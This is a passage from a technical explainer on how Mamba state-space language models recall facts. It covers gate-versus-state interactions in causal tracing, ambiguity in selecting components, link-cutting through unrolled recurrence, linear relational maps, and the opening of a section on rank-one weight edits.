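s g − s* g* = δs g* + s* δg + δs δg

The first two terms are the effects of restoring s and g separately. The third term, which is 2 × 2 = 4 in the toy case, appears only when the experimenter restores both. The subtraction leaves only this third term.

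The same account would explain why the remainder disappears at the late site. Both prompts end in "played", so the residual stream at that token is identical in the two runs until information about the athlete arrives. In the blocks that first bring in this information, the gate is therefore nearly the same in both runs, which makes δg and the third term close to zero. If g stays at 3 in the toy case, the corruption lowers the output from 9 to 3, and restoring s alone recovers all 6 lost units. But at the last subject token, the runs differ from the first layer onward, so both s and g can change.

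This explanation is inferred from the block's equation, and Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test it. One could test it by computing the three terms for each block, multiplying each by W_o, and adding them one at a time to the residual stream of the corrupted run. If the third term alone has a large effect at the early site, the interaction between s and g matters there.

The way the experiment measures effects could also leave a remainder, even if the effects of s and g on the logit gap added up. In the earlier two-answer example, restoring one third and two thirds of the gap gave indirect effects of about 0.24 and 0.76. If s and g each restored a third, subtracting their separate effects from the joint effect would leave more than a quarter of the total. Using windows of ten blocks makes the effects of s and g even harder to separate. Restoring s in one block changes the residual stream,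 which changes the gates of the blocks above it, so the effect measured for s includes some effect of g.

W_o is still important, because everything a block writes passes through it. But this is true of every block at every token, whatever the text is about, so that role doesn't show whether W_o stores facts. Testing that requires changing the matrix itself, as rank-one edits do.

### Why does the gate matter more when blocked?

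The multiplication would also explain why, at the early site, restoring g did little but blocking it did more damage than blocking s. In the toy case, restoring g alone recovers 2 of the 8 lost units, so g appears to account for a quarter of the effect. But if s and g both start at their clean values, setting g back to 1 lowers the output from 9 to 3, a loss of 6 units, so g appears to account for three quarters.

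Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme form of this pattern as an AND gate, like the neuron in their "Nobel Peace" example. Corrupting either input breaks the output, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one does nothing. An OR gate needs only one clean input, so restoring either one brings the answer back, and corrupting just one has no effect. The product of s and g is a softer version of the AND gate, and an exact one if both corrupted values are zero.

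*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this argument and adds that restoring and corrupting both find inputs whose effects simply add up. It therefore combines the two methods, as does *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). By this standard, the weak effect of restoring g is poor evidence against the gate, and the blocking result deserves more weight.

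The ranking of g above s is weaker evidence of g's importance than it looks. Restoring the vector at "Jordan" returns the next block's gate to its clean value, because the gate depends only on that vector. It restores s only partly, because the convolution and the memory may still contain earlier pieces of the wrong name. Suppose that in the toy case g returns to 3 but s returns to 2 instead of 3, so the output is 6. Blocking g then lowers the output to 2, while blocking s lowers it only to 3, even though g and s play symmetrical roles in the product.

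Blocking also can't show what the gate contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components does not distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that amplifies a signal travelling by another route. A Mamba gate can only scale what s contains, but it scales each channel separately, so it can determine which parts of s reach the residual stream. The fact could be in the content of s, in the pattern of g, or only in their combination.

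### Can different components produce the same effect?

Blocking can miss components that back each other up. In transformers, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect several backup paths for the same function. Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for this kind of ambiguity in Mamba-2 in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*.

The step size Δ controls how strongly a token overwrites the memory. Each channel has its own Δ in Mamba-1, while Mamba-2 groups a block's channels into heads and all the channels in a head share one Δ. Jiang and Zhang studied the "state sink", a tendency for Δ to be unusually large at tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. Although this behaviour differs from factual recall, their experiment tests an assumption that studies of factual recall also make, that the components found to have a causal effect are where the computation happens.

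The researchers selected heads in two ways. Set A contains the specialists, whose Δ activation exceeds a fixed threshold at the start-of-text marker but at no other kind of boundary token. Set B contains the same number of heads, chosen for the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set has 254 heads, and only 13 are in both. They then silenced each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting new lines and the first eight tokens after the start of the text.

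The table shows how much more silencing each set of heads raises the model's prediction loss, in nats, than silencing random sets of the same size. One extra nat means the model gives the correct tokens, on (geometric) average, about 37 percent of their former probability. A negative number means the heads mattered less than random ones.

| Silenced heads | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, new lines | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, new lines |
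|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Set B | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Set A without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Set B without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

A researcher who tried only one selection method would have found a set of heads with a clear causal effect and could have called it the circuit for the state sink. The other method would have found an almost entirely different set with an effect at least as large. The few shared heads are important, but they don't account for the whole effect, since in every column at least one of the sets still does clear damage without them. Which set does so depends on the size of the model and the tokens being predicted.

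The effects of different heads don't add up either. Jiang and Zhang also identified 1,810 "dual" heads in the larger model, which respond to two kinds of boundary token. Silencing these alone reduced the loss on new lines by 0.87 nats, but silencing them when the specialists were already silent raised it by 1.86 nats, from 7.50 to 9.36. Subtraction would therefore be a misleading way to measure each group's contribution, as it may be for s and g.

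Changing the specialists' Δ, the signal used to find them, moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output raised it by 1.49 to 7.32 nats. Jiang and Zhang can't tell which part of the output matters, because the two interventions they used to silence it gave identical results in every condition. Separating the gate from the rest of the head would take a different intervention, and Mamba-2.8b presents much the same difficulty.

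The main experiment was registered in advance, but the comparison with the shared heads removed and the one between Δ and output were added during revision. The error ranges treat the selected sets as fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty about which heads to select. Neither limitation is likely to account for the large effects, but the exact ranking of the sets may not hold for other texts.

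Jiang and Zhang list the work of Sen Sharma and colleagues among the earlier localizations that should be re-examined. As stated, their concern applies to models whose channels share Δ, but the channels of Mamba-2.8b, a Mamba-1 model, don't share it. The tracing experiments also restored whole states rather than individual channels. In Mamba-1, Jiang and Zhang found that the selected channels did carry the effect on tokens after the start of the text, and they suspect that the shared Δ causes the ambiguity in Mamba-2. To support this, they randomly grouped Mamba-1's channels into units as large as Mamba-2's heads. About 29 percent of these units were still specialists, compared with 5 percent of Mamba-2's heads, so larger units alone don't explain the difference. This control doesn't rule out other differences between the models, such as memory size.

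One of their results suggests that Mamba-1 isn't free of the problem. They hid a piece of information in a text of 1,024 tokens and tested whether Mamba-1 2.8B could retrieve it, which is copying from the prompt and not factual recall. The model succeeded in all 30 trials. It failed in all 30 after they silenced the specialist channels, while silencing a random set of the same size did no harm. But a control that silenced non-specialist channels chosen for high Δ activation also reduced the successes to zero. The same control left retrieval intact in Mamba-2 2.7B.

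Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting components by a second method, then silencing only those that one method picked and the other did not. For facts in Mamba-2.8b, one could rank the channels at the last subject token by how much restoring them makes "basketball" more likely, then rank them again by how much corrupting them makes it less likely. If silencing the channels found by only one method still affects the answer, neither list is the only location of the fact.

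## How does information about the subject reach the end of the prompt?

Causal tracing locates the transfer of information from the last subject token to the last prompt token near layer 46 of Mamba-2.8b, and suggests that s, the output of the Conv + SSM path, carries it. To learn which transfers the model relies on in an ordinary run, researchers block them and measure how much the answer's probability falls. In a transformer, this takes a small change to the attention scores, a technique called attention knockout. Mamba has no attention scores, and the two research groups that adapted the technique did so in different ways. Their findings agree on when information about the subject moves, but differ on when information about the relation moves.

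### Cutting a link in a transformer

An attention head at token q computes a score for every token up to and including q, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. To cut the link from token k to token q, Geva and colleagues set the score for k to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. They did this in every head of several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J).

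Token k keeps its own vector, and every token other than q can still receive information from it. The experiment therefore measures how much the model relies on direct transfer from k to q in those layers. Information can still reach q indirectly, for instance from "Jordan" to "professionally" in one layer and from "professionally" to "played" in the next.

Geva and colleagues also found that the relation's links matter at lower layers than the subject's, whether the prompt mentions the relation or the subject first, so the order across layers doesn't simply follow word order.

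### Unrolling the recurrence

Mamba's recurrence passes a memory from token to token and never compares two tokens directly. Still, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that one can rewrite it in a form that resembles attention. Starting from an empty memory, the first three updates of one channel are

z_1 = B̄_1 c_1

z_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 c_1 + B̄_2 c_2

z_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 c_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 c_2 + B̄_3 c_3

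Each token has its own term in the sum, and each later token multiplies that term by one more decay factor. The readout at token q multiplies the memory by C_q, so token k contributes the following amount to s_q:

C_q (Ā_q ⋯ Ā_(k+2) Ā_(k+1)) B̄_k c_k

The coefficient of c_k is a single number. Ali and colleagues put these numbers in a matrix, like attention weights, with a row for each receiving token q and a column for each source token k. The entries above the diagonal are zero because no token receives information from a later one.

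Mamba's matrices differ from those of ordinary attention. Each channel has its own matrix, so a block of Mamba-2.8b has 5,120, and Ali and colleagues note that a Mamba model typically has about a hundred times as many channels as a transformer has heads. Mamba doesn't apply a softmax to these matrices, so the entries in a row don't have to be positive or add up to one. If an experimenter removes one entry, the others don't change, whereas the remaining weights in an attention head grow so that they still add up to one.

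The entry for a pair of tokens also depends on all the tokens between them, because each one multiplies the entry by a decay factor. In the simplest case from Gu and Dao, each token replaces a share λ of a one-number memory. If λ is 0.6 at "Jordan", 0.1 at "professionally" and 0.2 at "played", the weight of "Jordan" at "played" is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. If λ were 0.5 at "professionally" and the same at the other two tokens, the weight would fall to 0.24.

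### The convolution leaves a leak

Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried to cut the link between tokens k and q by subtracting token k's contribution from s_q, which amounts to setting one entry of this matrix to zero in every channel. Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to token k from token q, both when copying and when recalling facts.

The matrix describes only how the recurrence moves c, but the convolution mixes the tokens before the block computes c. The convolution covers four positions, so the input a_k enters c_k, c_(k+1), c_(k+2) and c_(k+3). Setting the entry for k to zero removes the copy in c_k and leaves the other three. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which Endy and colleagues use, "by" comes three positions after "Music", so c at "by" already includes information from "Music" before the recurrence begins.

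Subtracting the other copies as well would require knowing their sizes, which can't be determined exactly because of the SiLU function after the convolution. SiLU acts on the sum of four inputs, and the result differs from applying it to each input separately and adding the outputs. Suppose that in one channel the convolution adds 1 from "Music" and 1 from "is". The block then computes SiLU(2) = 1.762, while SiLU(1) is 0.731, which gives only 1.462 for the two words together. Three reasonable ways to divide the 1.762 between the two words give three different answers.

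| Way of measuring a word's share | "Music" | "is" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the word and see how far the output falls | 1.031 | 1.031 | 2.061 |
| Apply SiLU to the word's input alone | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Hold SiLU's multiplier fixed at its value for the sum | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.762 |

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, use the second method, which came closer to the true output than the alternatives they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, their measure of the remaining error rose from 0.21 in the lowest third of the layers to 0.57 in the highest third. This is a problem for research on factual recall, because the subject's information moves to the end of the prompt in the upper layers. The error disappeared only when they removed the SiLU and trained the model further. The altered model scored 83.3 for German-to-English translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a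 model that kept the SiLU and had the same extra training.

The third method, from *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025), treats the sigmoid inside SiLU as a constant for a given prompt. The convolution, SiLU, recurrence and gate then combine into one matrix per channel, and the shares add up to the right total. The shares still can't be used to predict what would happen without "Music", because removing it would also change the sigmoid.

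The size of the leak in a real model is hard to judge, but some translation results suggest that the plain matrix misses a lot. Pitorro and Treviso tested how well different methods recover known word pairs between German sentences and their English translations. In the best layer of each of two Mamba-1 models, the plain matrix had alignment error rates of 0.84 and 0.85, while their method, which accounts for the convolution, had 0.46 and 0.44. Their method also accounts for the gate and W_o, so the convolution may explain only part of the improvement.

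### Blocking everything a token sends

Sen Sharma and colleagues gave up on blocking single links and instead blocked token k's input to the entire Conv + SSM path. They used mean ablation, replacing a_k with the mean of a over 10,000 tokens from WikiText-103. Because the replacement comes before the convolution, it removes all four copies at once. The residual stream and the gate at token k keep their values in that block.

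The researchers used 700 facts from the same six relations as in the tracing experiments and ablated windows of ten layers. They report the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a change of −0.5 means the probability fell by half.

Ablating the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, reduced the probability by up to 50 percent in the early-middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that Mamba passes on information about the relation in those layers, as GPT models do.

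Ablating all the subject tokens did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name at the name's last token, and at layers 43 to 48. The second range agrees well with the handover near layer 46 and with the large effect of restoring s at the last prompt token. Each number is the middle layer of a window, so the windows in that range together cover roughly layers 38 to 53.

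When the researchers ablated only the last subject token, the damage peaked around layers 20 and 21. Ablation in very early layers did less harm, apparently because later layers could compensate. Above layer 30, the effect followed the same pattern as ablating the whole subject but was weaker. Causal tracing found large effects at the last subject token, but Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this token doesn't always hold all the information, since "Eiffel" identifies the building better than "Tower" does.

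The result at layers 20 and 21 probably has little to do with movement between tokens. In the block's equations, c_k affects s_k as well as the later tokens, so replacing a_k also disrupts the update the block adds at token k. Path blocking showed that updates at the last subject token matter up to about layer 27 or 28. The drop near layer 20 is consistent with this enrichment of the subject token, which is also how Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret it.

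The same side effect complicates the result for the relation. Ablating "professionally" removes what the word sends to "played", but it also changes how the model processes "professionally" and may disturb the model's memory of Jordan. Mamba-1 computes the step size Δ from c, so if the average input produces a larger Δ than "professionally" would, more of the subject's information decays before the end of the prompt. The fall of up to 50 percent therefore shows that the model needs normal inputs at these tokens. Loss of information about the relation is the most obvious reason, but there may be others.

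### Cutting single links after all

Endy and colleagues went back to cutting single links, by setting the matrix entries to zero. They cut the links from a group of tokens to the last prompt token in all channels of nine consecutive layers. They tested three sizes of Mamba-1 (130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters), three similar sizes of Mamba-2, and Falcon-Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters and the Mamba-1 design. For comparison, they also tested the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

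The idea of a link is more natural in Mamba-2 because its recurrence is mathematically equivalent to a kind of attention without softmax. The usual software never computes the attention matrix, so Endy and colleagues rewrote the layer to build it explicitly. The leak remains, however, because Mamba-2 also has a convolution and a SiLU before the recurrence.

The 672 facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. Using only facts that all the main models answered correctly keeps differences in knowledge from affecting the comparison. The patterns were nearly the same when the researchers tested each model on all the facts that it answered correctly.

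Cutting off the subject in the late-intermediate layers lowered the probability of the answer in both the transformers and Mamba. The Mamba models were most sensitive at about 70 percent of their depth, or layer 45 in a model with 64 blocks. The drop grew with the width of the window, but its position stayed the same. Mean ablation, a different intervention applied to other facts, located the transfer at nearly the same depth.

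The architectures differed on the other links. Cutting the link from the prompt's first token to its last hurt GPT-2 and nearly all the versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, but had no significant effect in Mamba. Endy and colleagues connect this to earlier work on attention sinks, which found that heads place a lot of weight on the first token mainly when attention uses normalization. A softmax head's weights must sum to one even if no token contains anything useful, while Mamba's entries can all be close to zero.

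GPT-2 relied strongly on the relation tokens in its earliest layers, and less and less after that. The Mamba models relied on them significantly only in the later layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found the opposite, which is the main disagreement between the two studies.

### Slow and fast channels

Endy and colleagues also asked which channels carry information about the subject. They sorted each layer's channels by learned decay rate. They called the third with the slowest decay context-dependent and the third with the fastest decay context-independent. They then cut the links from the subject to the last prompt token for one group of channels at a time.

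Cutting only the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fast ones had little or no effect. This was true in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, and in the smaller models. The researchers describe the finding as correlational.

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of decay. If a channel keeps 20 percent of its memory at each token, only 0.03 percent is left after five tokens, so the entry is almost zero even without the cut. A channel that keeps 90 percent still has 59 percent. The fast channels could therefore hardly have mattered at such distances unless the model had learned to make Δ very small at the tokens in between. The slowest third alone accounts for nearly the whole effect, which is more informative because it leaves little for the middle third to contribute.

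When the researchers cut the links from relation tokens instead, the slow and fast channels behaved alike. This makes sense if relation tokens usually come right before the end of the prompt, as in "is owned by", because even a channel that loses information quickly can carry it over one or two tokens.

### A rise in the right answer

One of the links runs from the last prompt token to itself. This link is the token's diagonal entry in the matrix, and it determines how much of the token's own input reaches s through the recurrence. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting this link in the upper layers first lowered the probability of the right answer. When the window of cut layers reached the last layers, the probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. By cutting the link in one layer at a time, Endy and colleagues traced the rise in Mamba-1 to the last layer. They call the result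 surprising and leave the explanation to future work. Mamba-2 doesn't depend on this link in the same way, although cutting the relation tokens in its last layers also makes the probability drop and then rise.

The experiment does not show that the last block suppresses facts stored in the model, because it used only prompts that the models answered correctly. The right answer was already the most probable token in every case, so anything that sharpened the output distribution would raise its probability. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven alternatives have 0.1 each, multiplying all the logits by five raises the answer's probability to 0.97 without changing the stored facts.

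The last block of Mamba-1 may thus spread probability over several plausible continuations, and the cut may stop it from doing so. Endy and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose adjusting the final layer to change a model's language distribution while preserving its factual accuracy. Repeating the cut on facts that the model gets wrong would help to test this explanation. If the probability of the wrong answers also rose to nearly 1, the cut would be affecting the model's confidence, not its recall.

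### Are the cuts valid despite the leak?

Sen Sharma and colleagues had abandoned this method because token k remained accessible after the cut. Endy and colleagues reply that a simple implementation reproduces the patterns known from attention knockout in transformers. This resemblance only partly supports the method, because the experiment is supposed to find out whether Mamba behaves like a transformer. Endy and colleagues don't measure how much information still gets through, and they list the convolution among the operations that act on each token independently, although it mixes four tokens.

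The leak does not undermine their main result, because information that slips past a cut can only make the cut less harmful. If the probability still drops sharply, the model must have relied on what the researchers removed, and its true reliance on the subject may be greater than they measured. The experiment could still mislead if the cut itself produces unnatural values of s, which would disturb any model. Endy and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the damage occurs only at particular depths, as one would expect if the model had lost specific information.

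Finding no effect is much weaker evidence, because the information could have passed through the convolution instead. This matters most for the relation tokens, which often lie within the three positions that the convolution covers. In "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution carries information from "is" and "owned" to "by" in every block, regardless of any change to the matrix.

### Why the relation appears at different depths

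| | Sen Sharma and colleagues | Endy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Replace a_k with its mean | Set the matrix entry for k and q to zero |
| Where information from k is lost | At k and at all later tokens | At the last prompt token |
| Copies made by the convolution | Blocked | Open |
| Facts | 700 from RELATIONS | 672 from CounterFact |
| Subject matters most | Earliest layers, then layers 43 to 48 | About 70 percent of the depth |
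| Relation matters most | Early-middle layers | Later layers |

The two experiments block different destinations. Both findings could be correct if information first moves among the tokens of the relation and later reaches the last prompt token. Mean ablation would detect the early movement, while cutting the links to the last token would detect only the later step. For the subject, the same difference explains why only mean ablation shows damage in the earliest layers, where the model combines the parts of a name.

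But cutting links to the last token did reveal early use of the relation in GPT-2. Mamba may take a less direct route, or its last token may also receive the relation early but the convolution prevents the experiment from detecting this. A third possible explanation is that mean ablation has side effects, which might exaggerate the importance of the relation tokens in the early-middle layers.

A more exact cut seems possible, though neither paper describes one. The SiLU prevents an experimenter from subtracting a token's share, but one could run the Conv + SSM path twice in each block, first normally and then with a_k replaced by its mean. One would use the second result only for s at the last prompt token, so all other tokens would keep their normal values. The convolution could not carry a copy of a_k into that result. To protect the memory of the subject, one could also keep Δ, B and C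 from the first run at every token, although these would still reflect a_k to some degree.

If removing the relation tokens in this way lowered the probability in the early-middle layers, the open convolution would explain why Endy and colleagues saw no early effect. If it didn't, the early effect of mean ablation would have to come from the tokens in between or from side effects of the ablation. Testing prompts with a longer gap between the relation and the last token would be a simpler check, since the convolution in a single block could not span it.

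## Can the step from subject to attribute be replaced by a linear map?

Path blocking suggests that by about layer 28, the vector at "Jordan" contains most of what Mamba needs to name his sport. The remaining 36 blocks turn this vector into "basketball" at the end of the prompt, using gates, SiLU functions and decay rates that depend on the input. For any one relation, their combined effect might still be simple enough to approximate with a linear map. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) tested this in transformers by replacing the whole computation after the subject's vector with one matrix and one offset, together called a linear relational embedding. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to Mamba-2.8b.

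### Approximating the model with its own derivatives

Let x be the residual stream at the last subject token after a chosen layer, and let y be the final-layer vector at the last prompt token. For a fixed relation, the rest of the model is a function F that maps x to y.

The Jacobian J of this function is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of y changes when the j-th number of x changes. Near one subject, with vector x_1 and Jacobian J_1, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

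F(x) ≈ F(x_1) + J_1 (x − x_1)

This is the equivalent of replacing a curve with its tangent. A tangent at Michael Jordan may be a poor guide to other athletes, so the method averages over several example subjects x_i:

J = mean of J_i

b = mean of [F(x_i) − J_i x_i]

F(x) ≈ β J x + b

Sen Sharma and colleagues used five examples per relation. Hernandez and colleagues used eight, but found that for most relations the results level off after five. When they computed the derivatives for one example, they put the other examples in front of the prompt to show the model what kind of answer to give.

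The map comes from the model's derivatives, so it doesn't require training a classifier on the relation. In GPT-J, it reproduced the model's answers better than a linear regression fitted to eight examples.

### The scale, the rank and the source layer

The scale β corrects for a Jacobian J that underestimates how much y changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues found that the actual change between pairs of subjects was about 2.5 times as large as J predicts for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for capitals, so F must be steeper between subjects than at the subjects themselves. Raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased the average share of GPT-J's answers that the map reproduced from 43 to 59 percent.

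Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a variant that also scales the matching part of the offset, which makes the role of β easier to see:

F(x) ≈ mean of [F(x_i) + β J_i (x − x_i)]

The first term is the average output for the examples, so only the second term depends on x. If β is too small, the average dominates and the map gives nearly every subject the same answer.

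The rank ρ is the number of directions the experimenter keeps in J, starting with those that affect the output most. It matters mainly for inverting the map. If J multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, the inverse multiplies them by 0.1 and 100, so noise in the weak direction outweighs the useful signal. In GPT-J, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, inversion worked less well above rank 256, while the map's forward predictions remained stable.

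The source layer is the layer after which the experimenter reads x. If it is very early, the map can fail because the model has not yet added attributes to the subject's vector. The map can also fail in late layers. For athletes' sports in GPT-J, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then got much worse. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers erase information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. Another possible explanation, based on the knockout results, is that later tokens have already received the information they need, so y barely depends on x anymore. Both explanations fit the finding that the drop disappeared when the answer came directly after the name, because the last subject token was then also the last prompt token.

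Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the scale, rank and layer by grid search. They searched Mamba only up to layer 48, just above the handover near layer 46.

### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top-ranked token. Hernandez and colleagues count only facts that the model answers correctly, so a faithful prediction on their test is also correct. They compare only the first token of each answer.

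A map could score well by reading information that the model itself ignores. Causality tests for this by running the map in reverse. To change Jordan's sport to soccer, the experimenter takes y from the Jordan prompt and y′ from the Pelé prompt, and computes the change to Jordan's vector that should produce the difference:

Δx = J⁻¹ (y′ − y)

In practice, J⁻¹ is the inverse of the low-rank version of J. The experimenter adds Δx to Jordan's vector and lets the model continue. The intervention succeeds if "soccer" becomes the top-ranked token, and causality is the share of interventions that succeed.

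Average causality in GPT-J was 81 percent, well above average faithfulness. The reverse test is probably easier, because Δx only has to push the vector far enough for the model's own later layers to reach the new answer. Causality is also better evidence that the map has the right direction than that it has the right scale. If βJ were the true slope, Δx would have to be divided by β, but Hernandez and colleagues left out the division because larger changes worked better.

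### From country to capital

The RELATIONS dataset has 24 countries with their capitals. Suppose that France is one of the examples and Japan is not. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is". Save x at "France" and y at "is", and compute the Jacobian.
2. Repeat this for the other example countries and average the results to get J and b.
3. Run the prompt for Japan, take its x at the source layer, and compute βJx + b. Convert the result into token probabilities with the model's own output step. If "Tokyo" comes first, the map has reproduced the model's answer.
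4. To test causality, use the inverse to compute a change that should produce "Paris", add it to Japan's vector, and check the model's new answer.

Hernandez and colleagues tried several wordings for some relations in GPT-J. The ranges below show how the average scores varied with the wording.

| Relation | Facts in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 24 | 84 to 87 percent | 92 to 94 percent |
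| Sport of an athlete | 318 | 78 to 81 percent | 90 percent |
| Occupation of a person | 821 | 41 to 46 percent | 55 to 58 percent |

The score for capitals is less precise than it looks because only 16 countries remain for testing after eight are set aside as examples. Each country therefore accounts for about six percentage points. Averaging over 24 random choices of examples, as Hernandez and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one choice, but the number of countries stays the same.

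### Ten relations in Mamba, eleven in Pythia

The map was more than 50 percent faithful for 10 of the 26 factual relations in Mamba-2.8b and for 11 in Pythia-2.8b. In both models, it did poorly on relations with many different answers.

The two counts are close, but the models could still differ greatly on individual relations. A relation that scores 55 percent in one model and 95 in the other adds one to both counts. A gap of two points, from 49 to 51 percent, is enough to make the counts differ. Comparing the models relation by relation would be more informative. When Hernandez and colleagues ranked relations by faithfulness, GPT-J's ranking correlated with GPT-2 XL's at 0.85 and with LLaMA-13B's at 0.71, while the correlation between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B was 0.58. Even transformers can therefore differ noticeably in which relations are close to linear.

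For some relations, one matrix and one offset can approximate the combined effect of Mamba's gates and selective recurrence. But even if Mamba and Pythia agreed closely on every relation, they might still use different mechanisms, because the method approximates only the overall map from x to y. Attention could copy the attribute to the end of the prompt in Pythia while a recurrent memory carries it there in Mamba, and the two Jacobians could still look alike.

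### How much does 50 percent mean?

A linear map can score above 50 percent without capturing much about individual subjects. If three fifths of the landmarks in a dataset are in Europe, a map that always outputs "Europe" scores 60 percent, while choosing at random among five continents would score only 20 percent. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare their scores with random choice, but always giving the most common answer is a harder baseline to beat.

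*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) made this harder comparison for trained linear maps in four transformers from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The maps beat the most common answer by 33 to 37 percentage points, so default answers don't explain all of their success, though they can still explain the score of a particular relation. For the relation between people and their universities, Rohweder and colleagues found that the transformer OLMo-3-7B gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produces this token would be 59 percent faithful and couldn't distinguish one university from another. This relation is one of the 26 that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested.

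Measured faithfulness also depends on which answer counts as correct. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) reports an average faithfulness of 41 percent for the Jacobian method in GPT-J, but it compares the map's output with the true attribute instead of the model's answer. Facts that GPT-J doesn't know can then lower the map's score, which probably explains part of the difference from the original 59 percent.

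### Why some relations work better than others

Hernandez and colleagues found no linear method that exceeded 6 percent for companies' CEOs, even though GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. They suggest that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that the encoding may require several layers together. But a large set of answers also makes the test harder, because with hundreds of possible names, a small error in the predicted vector is enough to rank the wrong one first.

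Rohweder and colleagues argue that much of the variation in the linear map's faithfulness comes from the subject's vector, not from the relation. They ran OLMo-3-7B on the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and computed Jacobians for subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They used these Jacobians to convert the difference between a subject's vector and those of the others into a ranking of tokens. The ranking contains no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations, the rank of the model's answer predicted the linear map's faithfulness with a correlation of 0.74. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.50.

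On this account, a linear map works when the attribute is already prominent in the subject's vector before the model applies the relation. The number of possible answers still matters at the extremes. The map predicts the gender of a name better than expected from the readout, because there are only two possible answers, and predicts people's parents worse than expected. The evidence is correlational but fits the enrichment account.

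Hernandez and colleagues also show that the vector can contain an attribute that the model doesn't produce. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first in 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54 percent.

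### Is the matrix specific to the relation?

Two transformer studies suggest that J is less specific than a procedure for looking up, say, capitals. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations, and some maps scored above 70 percent on a relation they were not made for. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something. The maps also overlap enough to compress well. The matrices for 47 relations in GPT-J have about 788 million entries when stored separately, but a jointly trained version with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the facts better than the Jacobian method.

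Rohweder and colleagues split the map into its two terms, the offset b and the subject term βJx, and combined the offset of one relation with the subject term of another. They used 24 athletes and 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The table shows how many correct attributes each combination produced.

| Relation supplying the offset | Subjects | Its own subject term | Subject term from the paired relation | Offset alone |
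|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city of a country | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position of an athlete | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport of an athlete | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the offset for capitals, the matrix for largest cities produced as many capitals as the matrix for capitals did. So the offset seems to determine which attribute the map returns, while the matrix supplies information about the subject that can serve several relations. Both pairs consist of similar relations, so the result may not extend to less similar ones, such as a person's sport and birthplace. If Mamba works similarly, its 10 successful relations may not correspond to 10 separate linear mechanisms.

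The 16 relations that fell short in Mamba are harder to interpret. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used linear probes at every layer of three transformers and found that the probes could read attributes from subject vectors, most clearly at about 75 percent of the depth. Hernandez and colleagues caution that a trained probe can learn to solve the task on its own, so its success doesn't show that the model reads the attribute in the same way. Still, the probe results make a failed Jacobian map weak evidence that the attribute is missing from the subject's vector. In Mamba, the attribute could be absent, it could be present but reach the answer through a strongly nonlinear computation, or five examples could be too few for a good approximation.

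## How does a rank-one edit work in a model without MLPs?

A linear map can recover Jordan's sport from the vector at his name, but it doesn't show which weights put the information there. Changing the weights tests this more directly. If a small change to one matrix makes Mamba-2.8b continue "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "soccer" without changing its other answers, that matrix can at least store the fact. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to run this test on GPT models, where it changes the second matrix of one MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, but ROME's algebra works for any matrix that maps one vector to another.

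### A matrix as a memory

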